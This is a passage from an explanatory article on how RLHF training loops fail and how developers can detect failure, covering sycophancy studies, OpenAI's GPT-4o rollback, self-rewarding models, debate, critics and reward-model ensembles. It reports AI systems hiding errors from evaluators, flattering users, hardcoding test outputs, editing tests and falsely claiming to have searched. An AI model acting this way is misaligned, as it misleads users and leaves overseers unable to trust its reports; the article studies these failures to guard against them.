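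More rounds won't help if labellers' beliefs stay the same, but those beliefs could change. Once the agent always tries the installation and hides its failures, every empty log conceals a failed installation. A labeller who knew this would value the log at −6 and prefer a visible error. Lang and colleagues note that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves. Developers could therefore help correct the loop by investigating some empty logs between rounds and telling labellers what they found.

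Another approach is to model labellers' beliefs and correct for them. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the labeller's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so labellers' choices can only be used to estimate an average value for the two cases, however many comparisons they make.

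In practice, developers don't know what labellers believe about everything a model might have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features of the model's behaviour, and relaxes the requirement to model them exactly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the theory to cases where evaluators may not have time to read an agent's full record. The theory shows that the incentive exists under its assumptions, but the small simulations can't show how strongly it affects deployed models.

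### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sycophancy is a common form of this problem: a model tells users what they believe or want to hear, even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preferences encourage it. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of completions from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices.

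Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which completion people preferred, though they also favoured truthful completions. No single feature changed a completion's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify even a small preference. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained to the optimum would multiply the probability of such completions relative to others by 11.

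The team also showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, two replies to a stranger's misconception, one correcting it and one endorsing it, and asked them to choose. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time, even though the correction included an explanation. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the team had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Ordinary sycophantic replies would probably be preferred less often, but heavy optimisation could produce replies like these.

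Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to separate valid claims from invalid ones in three preference datasets. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable completion minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

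| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two completions were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, much of the preference for agreement was appropriate, although Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries, slightly favoured pushback on such claims.

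Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that people generally reward flattery. They warn, however, that a reward model could learn to favour agreement in general from cases where agreeing was right. The error would be in the reward model, since the labellers chose correctly, and more comparisons involving false claims could fix it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when such a bias changes the policy. With very light training, the policy agrees with false beliefs more often if agreeing completions score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavier training, the highest scores matter more. Suppose nine of ten agreeing completions would each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, a crude one, would win only 1% of the time. The agreeing completions score about 0.09 lower on average, so very light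 training makes the policy agree less. With $\beta = 1$, the policy already agrees more, because training shifts probability towards the nine convincing completions.

To see how common the bias is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting completions for each prompt in a set where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models scored the agreeing completions higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring completion from a larger number of samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

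Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many ways to test it. These raters may also fail to notice the sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

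Labels aren't the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added user ratings to the training of a widely used product. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

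OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

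The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test of the update without the new signal.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

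The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating that OpenAI had added to training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in those ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when the same pool of labellers trained and judged their summariser, which copied text from its source. Meta's live test did expose the faulty version 12 because it measured engagement, which was what Meta wanted, whereas OpenAI wanted something that users' immediate reactions didn't capture.

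After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The episode shows that users can give good ratings to a model that its developer considers worse. It doesn't show the error growing from round to round, because OpenAI replaced the model within days.

### What would help labellers?

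Expert labellers may notice errors that others miss. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts and found that the two groups often disagreed about individual items, although their labels ranked models in the same order. A ranking averages over many items, while a reward model learns from each one, so the choice of labeller may matter more for training than for ranking models. The disagreement doesn't prove that the experts were right, though, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) found it hard to get experts to agree even when paying them $250 an hour.

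Experts are also expensive. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven practitioners said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. At $250 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, a round of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $417,000.

More time should help when labellers have the evidence but can't read it all. A QuALITY passage is about 3,700 words long, so finishing it in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. However, Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how far extra time would have reduced the errors. Extra time also wouldn't show labellers an error message that is hidden from them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback with hindsight instead, which would help if the consequences of a bad answer show up later.

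The evidence that better instructions help is mostly indirect. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the way developers recruit and question people affects how much those people reward agreement, but no experiment held everything else constant. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI's suggestions were right 68% of the time when they had to enter corrections and 66% when they didn't. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also earned more for correct judgements, but wrong answers still misled them.

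Developers can instead correct the scores. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation that the reward model scored, and the completions it ranked highest became less sycophantic. This suggests the reward model had learned something about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. If every agreeing completion scored 0.41 too high, the penalty would be 0.41. They didn't test the penalty in training, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

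The best-supported remedy is to choose tasks where judging stays easier than doing, and to give the judge what it needs to judge well. Chandna and colleagues' rerun with full passages supports this, although both the policy and the judge received the passages. On APPS, rewarding success on the two easiest tests produced programs that fooled people, while rewarding success on the full set (34 tests on average) produced more correct programs. But someone with no time limit had to write those tests, and many tasks people give language models have no such check. Where judging gets harder as the policy improves, labellers may need help from other models.

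## Can the judge improve along with the policy?

A judge is useful only if it can spot the mistakes that the policy still makes. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $q$, and a judge chooses between two of its answers. The choice matters only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the judge picks the right one in such pairs with probability $p$, the chosen answer is correct with probability

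$$q + q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

When the policy's accuracy $q$ is 50%, a judge with $p = 80\%$ raises it to 65%. Once $q$ has reached 90%, the same judge adds only 5 points, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. If $p$ then falls to 60%, the gain is less than 2 points. If $p$ falls below 50%, training on the judge's choices makes the policy worse.

Either of two conditions can keep $p$ high: spotting a mistake stays easier than avoiding it, or the judge learns from something the policy doesn't control. Developers have tried to secure one or both conditions by giving labellers AI help, letting the policy judge itself, training the judge on outside evidence, and replacing the judge with a program.

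### Helping labellers with other models

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. People first train models on tasks that they can judge unaided. Those models then help people judge harder tasks, which yields more capable helpers, and so on. To judge a novel, for example, someone could use one helper that summarises the plot and another that looks for contradictions, each trained with its own reward model. The proposal assumes that judging with help stays easier than doing the task and that errors don't build up. A person who relies on a faulty helper may train the next one badly.

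The simplest form of help is a critique written by a model. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that labellers noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critics to find bugs in code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

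If a critic reports bugs that don't exist, the false alarms can cancel out the benefit of using it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty. Unaided labellers catch 100 of the faulty programs, miss the other 100 and wrongly reject 40 sound ones, for a total of 140 mistakes. With a critic, they catch 160 and miss only 40, but they wrongly reject 120 sound programs, for a total of 160 mistakes. They find 60% more of the faulty programs, yet their labels are less accurate overall, so a count of flaws found can't show by itself that the labels have improved.

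A critic is also a policy, so it needs its own judge. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that if a critic is rewarded only for reaching the right verdict, a critique that gets there through wrong steps earns the same reward as a sound one. Its remedy is to have the model revise the answer several times using the critique, then add a reward that depends on how many revisions are correct. This method requires problems with known answers.

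For writing, where there are none, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses another model's scores as the critic's reward. It tries three versions. The first scores the critique itself, the second scores whether the revised text is better than the original, and the third scores everything together, including whether the revision fixed the weakness the critique identified. Only in the first version could a critique earn a high score by reading well without helping the writer. In all three, though, the critic can learn the scoring model's errors.

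Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the critic an opponent. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped that refuting a false claim would be easier than defending it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the passage, but the judges saw only what the debaters quoted from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

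Selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made these judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite, but their policy argued unopposed, and evaluators accepted most of its wrong answers. Having an opponent may explain the difference. However, Khan and colleagues' judges started without the evidence, so some of the gain must have come just from seeing quotations. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind compared debate with a judge answering directly. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

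These experiments measured how well people or models judged. They didn't train a policy on assisted labels for several rounds, so they don't show whether the policy would get better at the task or learn to exploit the assistance.

### A policy that scores its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) does without labellers once training is under way. The policy is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. It first learns from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. A model wrote the scores in those examples, and the researchers kept only the ones that agreed with human rankings. A round then goes like this:

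1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scores every answer three times, and the researchers take the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the policy to favour the higher-scoring one.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| | Before self-scoring | After one round | After two rounds |
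|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts on which it ranked every answer as people did | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers it scored 5 that people had ranked best | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

GPT-4, the judge on AlpacaEval, clearly rated the policy's answers higher after training. Some of this gain may be due to length, since the answers became more than twice as long and AI judges often rate longer answers higher. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their choices agreed with GPT-4's. Win rates did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3%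 to 57.7% over the two rounds.

The evidence that judging improved is weaker. The test set probably contained about 500 pairs, which would give each agreement figure a sampling error of nearly 2 points, roughly the size of one round's gain. Two of the other measures stopped rising or fell in the second round. Rewording the scoring prompt changed agreement far more than a round of training did. An earlier version of the model agreed with people 65.1% of the time with one prompt and 26.6% with another. The test also used answers written by people, whereas in the loop the judge scores the policy's own answers, which change every round. Its accuracy on human-written text is weak evidence of its accuracy on those.

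The paper predicts that the improvement will eventually level off but reports too few rounds to show when. Its loop never trained the policy to judge after the first stage, so any later gain in judging had to be a side effect of following instructions better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) calls this a major limitation and adds a third role. The model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a meta-judge that compares several of its own judgements of the same answer. It trains on the preferred judgements as well as the preferred answers. The method also had to control answer length, which would otherwise have kept growing.

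Four rounds of this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The method outperformed plain self-rewarding, and the model's judgements agreed more closely with those of people and of GPT-4. A model can therefore become a better judge without new human labels, at least for a while. This is likely in part because the same model may score an answer 2 on one attempt and 4 on the next two, and training it towards the more careful judgement removes some of that noise.

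*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. Each judgement is smaller and presumably easier, but the same model still writes the steps it judges.

### Why a shared blind spot goes uncorrected

Averaging several scores reduces random errors, but not errors that the model makes every time. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain medicine is safe in pregnancy, it will probably write that in its answers and also mark down answers that disagree. Human labellers who knew better would correct the mistake in the next round, but here the model that made it also provides that round's comparisons.

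*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version simple enough to follow exactly. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and each round measures its penalty from that same policy. With $\beta = 1$ and training to the optimum, every answer's probability is multiplied by itself and then rescaled:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^2$$

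Suppose there are only two possible answers.

| Rounds | Correct answer starts at 60% | Correct answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

The loop makes the policy more consistent, which helps on questions where its most probable answer is right and hurts by exactly as much on the rest. The paper proves that this kind of training can work, and it should work when the model is already right more often than wrong. A judge that writes out its reasoning may do better than a bare probability because the reasoning can reveal an error that the answer missed, though it draws on the same knowledge.

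Models also tend to favour text like their own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models scored their own text above other text that people considered equally good, and that the models best at recognising their own text showed this self-preference most strongly. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy writes both answers in every pair, so a uniform bonus for its own text would cancel out. But if the bonus is larger for the policy's most typical answers, training pushes the policy further towards them, much as in the table. Self-preference can also mislead developers who use the model to compare its answers with those of people or other models.

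Freezing the judge stops it from drifting along with the policy. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge is a fixed copy of the starting model. It compares the policy's completions two at a time on a single criterion, and a completion's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training adds new criteria along the way, with half the weight on the newest and the rest shared among the older ones so that the policy doesn't forget them. Asking one narrow question at a time should make judging easier than writing. But the frozen copy keeps every blind spot it started with and faces distribution shift like any fixed reward model.

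The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) concludes that judges and policies that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts. They then stop disagreeing, even though the errors remain.

### Judges that learn from outside evidence

A model can judge itself and still get evidence from elsewhere. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on three kinds of task at once: solving mathematics and coding problems, which a program marks; ranking answers that people or another AI model have already ranked; and answering open-ended prompts, for which it scores its own answers. The existing rankings give the model's judging a direct outside check. The reward for a ranking is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so a ranking of three answers with one pair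 reversed earns one third. The model trains on marked problems and existing rankings for 100 steps before its own scores are used.

Lu and colleagues then left out one kind of data at a time and tested the model's judgment on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known. Its Chat Hard category contains deliberately tricky comparisons.

| Training data | Chat Hard | Average of all four categories |
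|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 46.6 | 57.2 |
| Marked problems and self-scored prompts | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| Existing rankings only, in a separate reward model | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Existing rankings and self-scored prompts | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Existing rankings and marked problems | 73.7 | 85.2 |

Without the existing rankings, the model remained a poor judge and did about as well as guessing on the tricky comparisons. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards aren't enough to create a reliable judge, at least when starting from a base model. This doesn't conflict with the results of Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, because both started from models that already had some training from people.

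The best judge in the table never trained on its own scores. It was much worse at following open-ended instructions than a model trained on all three kinds of data, scoring 31.4% on AlpacaEval compared with 44.8%. The latter model narrowly beat one trained against a separate reward model, which scored 42.2%, but the base model had already scored 41.6%. The judging results cover only mixtures of two kinds of data, so they don't show how good a judge the best policy became.

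Moonshot AI relied more heavily on problems that a program could mark when it trained Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model acted as its own judge, comparing pairs of its completions using written criteria. It had first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI kept updating the judge with the current policy's attempts at the problems a program could mark. The idea was that continuing to learn to recognise correct solutions would also make the judge better at judging essays.

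This depends on judging skill carrying over between very different tasks, and the evidence for that is thin. In Lu and colleagues' table, adding marked problems to the rankings raised the average by 1.6 points, but nearly all of that came from Chat Hard, and the model's score for judging reasoning fell from 86.8 to 84.9. Kimi K2's benchmark results reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the judge contributed.

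Kimi K2's criteria also included rules against particular tricks. Answers could not begin by praising the user or the question, or contain sentences explaining why the answer was good. Such sentences might sway a judge without helping the user. Moonshot AI acknowledged that the rules also discouraged phrases like "I might be wrong", and that the model may therefore sound more certain than it should.

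For agents, the outside evidence can be whether the task succeeded. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent labels its progress as positive, neutral or negative before each action. The label guides the next action and can serve as a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. The environment adds a reward at the end, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an episode lasts up to 15 steps, so an agent that labeled every step positive could earn 1.5 points from its own labels, more than it would earn for buying the right product.

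How soon the self-assigned reward counted made a big difference to a policy with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Use of the agent's own labels | Success rate on WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Guidance, and full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance only | 49.2% |
| Guidance, and reward phased in at step 40 | 53.2% |
| The same, with the reward phased out again by step 80 | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels too early lowered the score by almost 10 points compared with never rewarding them. The policy did best when only the environment decided its reward at the beginning and the end. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from using the labels as guidance, which is a benefit of thinking before acting, not of having a better judge.

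The judge itself improved. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave one fixed policy guidance from the judge at different stages of training. The policy succeeded 18% of the time with guidance from step 10, 25% with guidance from step 40 and 27% with guidance from step 80. In a separate household simulation, a judge trained in advance with help from a much larger model did not work reliably. The researchers blame distribution shift, because that judge had learned from a fixed set of episodes.

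Outside evidence can also come before policy training. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a strong model writes scoring criteria for coding tasks by comparing attempts with their test results. It keeps a revised set only if that set ranks the attempts more accurately than the previous one. The policy then trains on those criteria without running the tests. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) does something similar with a frozen critic that predicts whether an idea will improve a machine-learning system. Even when the critic supplied the entire reward, the policy learned something useful over short runs of about 40 steps. Both methods save a lot of computation, but over longer runs they will probably fail in the same way as any frozen reward model.

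### Replacing the judge with a program

For some tasks, a program can verify whether an answer is right by running a test suite on code, comparing a number with the known answer, or checking every step of a formal proof. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, rewards based on such checks are now standard for mathematics and code, and policies can train on them for much longer than on preference reward models.

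One reason is that a checker doesn't have to extrapolate, since the same tests run on every program. Another is that the reward has a ceiling, whereas a learned score can keep rising as completions get stranger. Every passing answer gets the same reward, so once all of the policy's attempts at a problem pass, GRPO has no difference between them to reinforce.

The ceiling on reward also limits how strongly training selects for errors. Suppose half of a policy's programs are correct and one in 10,000 passes the tests by cheating. Both kinds earn the same reward, so training makes both more common in the same proportion, and only about one passing program in 5,000 is a cheat. A learned reward model might score the cheat above the correct programs, so that training favours it more each round. But at the same rate of cheating, on a problem so hard that only one program in a million is correct,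 cheats outnumber correct programs by 100 to 1, so training on that problem mostly teaches cheating.

Wang, Tian and colleagues describe coding agents that write the expected outputs directly into a program, copy the reference solution, or exploit quirks of the test environment. Other agents call a search tool because the reward requires it, then guess the answer. An agent that can edit the tests controls its own judge. Checkers that look only at the final answer also reward lucky guesses backed by invented reasoning. A proof checker rules out invalid steps, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended.

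Checkers usually need problems whose correct answers are available, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. No program can decide whether a story is moving or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that when a learned reward model did this job alone, its scores kept rising over 200 training steps in both clinical counselling and creative writing. On outside benchmarks, counselling fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training, and creative writing from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Written criteria can help, but they reward only the qualities their writers thought to include.

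### How large is the gap between judging and producing?

The formula at the start of this section suggests a way to measure the gap, which is to have a model pick among its own answers and see how much better the chosen answers are than the average one. Yuda Song and colleagues did this in 2024 for several families of models. The gain, relative to the room left for improvement, tended to grow with pretraining compute. There was little or no gain on factual questions, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. When they trained models repeatedly on their own selected answers, the gain disappeared within a few rounds.

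A model may also detect more flaws than it can explain. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could produce answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and describe what was wrong with the bad ones. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. Labellers can't use knowledge that a critique leaves out.

Liu and colleagues find that how well a model judges closely tracks how well it reasons, especially in mathematics and coding. When the policy is its own judge, both skills should therefore improve together, but this doesn't guarantee that the judge stays ahead. In the self-rewarding experiment with Llama 2, the model's agreement with people rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Using those figures for $p$ in the formula raises the possible gain by about 10% if $q$ stays the same. If the policy meanwhile went from 60% to 70% correct,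 there would be fewer mixed pairs, which would reduce the gain by 12.5% and leave it slightly smaller than before.

All these measurements compare the judge with a trusted answer, so they are easiest to make in mathematics and code, where a checker could often replace the judge anyway. For counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* cites research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated models' replies, even with a shared and calibrated rubric. If experts can't agree which reply is better, we can't measure how far ahead of the policy a judge is.

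## How can someone running the loop tell that it is failing?

The proxy score rises in both good and bad rounds, so developers need other measurements to tell the rounds apart. The most informative measurements require new human judgements. Developers must keep these judgements out of the training data, because a reward model will look accurate on comparisons it has already learned from.

### What to measure in each round

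Developers can first check how often the current reward model predicts people's choices in a fresh batch of comparisons, before it trains on them. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. If accuracy falls, developers can train the reward model on half of the batch and test it on the other half. A recovery like Meta's suggests that the completions were unfamiliar to the reward model rather than too close in quality to rank.

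The second check is whether people prefer the new policy. Labellers compare its completions with those of the policy from the start of the round, and developers compare the resulting win rate with the one the reward model predicts. Bai and colleagues describe such comparisons between snapshots as rigorous, but slow and expensive. Testing several snapshots shows roughly when the reward model's predictions began to diverge from the labellers' preferences.

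Other checks need no new labels. One is to compare the policy's scores with the range of scores in the reward model's training data. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team scored one policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, which revealed a difference that a single average would have hidden. Its helpfulness scores were still within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

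KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. Bai and colleagues found that the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence for much of training. We would expect this for small changes to the policy, which alter the score in proportion to their size and the divergence in proportion to the square of their size. Going from 4 to 16 nats should then about double the gain in score. The team conjectured that such regularities would help to detect unexpected behaviour. But the relation concerns only the proxy score, so a run can follow it while quality falls.

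Developers should measure diversity and style across many prompts, because some problems don't show up in a single comparison. A labeller who sees one pair at a time has no reason to object to a reply that begins with "Okay", but something has gone wrong if most replies begin that way. Developers should also track length across prompts and check whether people still prefer the new policy when the two completions are about equally long.

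All these measurements can look good when labellers share a mistake. To catch it, developers need independent experts who have the time and evidence that the labellers lacked. At $250 an hour, 200 ten-minute comparisons would cost about $8,300, so developers may be able to afford experts to check a round even when using them to label the training data would be too expensive.

### An invented example over three rounds

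Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about income tax. In each round, labellers make 400 comparisons between the new policy and the one that began the round, and experts make another 200. The experts are accountants who can look up the rules.

| Measurement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in proxy score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Win rate predicted by the reward model | 62% | 71% | 69% |
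| Win rate according to labellers | 60% | 48% | 67% |
| Win rate according to experts | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| Reward-model accuracy on fresh comparisons | 70% | 55% | 71% |
| KL divergence from the policy that began the round | 9 nats | 40 nats | 10 nats |
| Average length | 210 words | 380 words | 220 words |
| Answers that open with the same sentence | 3% | 34% | 4% |

Round 1 goes well. The reward model, the labellers and the experts all favour the new policy by similar margins.

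In round 2, the policy fills its answers with lists of tax forms. Labellers find these lists useless, but the reward model scores them highly because answers that named the right form were usually better in the earlier comparisons. The predicted win rate is 23 points above the one labellers report, a gap of about nine times the standard error. The completions are also longer and more repetitive, and the reward model is barely better than chance at ranking them. The developers discard this policy, add the new comparisons to the data, retrain the reward model, and begin round 3 from the round 1 policy.

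In round 3, the policy learns to state an exact deduction even when the amount depends on facts the user hasn't given. Labellers like the directness, and the reward model predicts their choices well. Length, diversity and divergence look normal. Only the accountants object. They prefer the round 3 answers in 41% of comparisons, which is 2.6 standard errors below an even split.

Developers who watched only the proxy score would have accepted the round 2 policy. Asking labellers would have led them to reject it, but they would still have accepted the round 3 policy.

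### Two reward models trained on separate halves

Bai and colleagues also used a test that needs no additional labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and used the other only for scoring. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other one, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. The team repeated the test with policies ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

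The test works because the two models make some different errors. Write the scores as

$$r_1 = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + s + e_2$$

where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is an error that both models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each. The difference between the scores is $e_1 - e_2$, so $s$ cancels out. Suppose training raises $r_1$ by 3 points, of which 1.5 are quality, 0.9 are shared error and 0.6 are the first model's own error. The second model's score rises by 2.4. The test reveals the 0.6, but the second score still overstates the improvement by 0.9.

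The two reward models are likely to share errors, because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves of the data and the compared completions came from the same language models. Bai and colleagues warn that the reward models may fail in correlated ways. Another of their tests shows the kind of error the models might share. People wrote two replies for the test. In one, the assistant admitted that it didn't know the answer and suggested a web search. In the other, it falsely claimed to have searched and gave subtly wrong facts about American elections. Anthropic's reward models scored the second reply much higher.

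In the tax example, round 3 would pass this test because both halves of the data contain the labellers' mistake. Round 2 might also pass if both reward models had learned to favour answers that name forms.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble uses several reward models, usually trained from different random seeds or on different data. Wide disagreement about a completion warns that at least some of their scores are unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

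$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. Disagreement among the models reflects only the part of the error that they don't share.

Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that optimising the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among them, reduced overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models often made similar errors. Ensembles built on separately pretrained language models did better than ensembles whose models differed only in their fine-tuning. For monitoring, it therefore makes sense to use reward models with different pretraining and, if possible, preference labels from different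 people.

### Signals from inside the models

A reward model turns each completion into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of reward hacking in that list. They train the reward model to compress each completion into a representation that keeps what predicts people's choices and discards the rest. They then measure how unusual a new completion's representation $h$ is among those of the starting policy, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

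$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation of the starting policy's completions and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary around it. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where completions normally vary little. Suppose the representation has just two independent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A completion that differs from the average by 0.5 on the first has a squared distance of 0.25, which is unremarkable. One that differs by 0.5 on the second has a squared distance of 25. If the features are normally distributed, only 1% of the starting policy's completions exceed 9.2, so a threshold there would flag the second completion.

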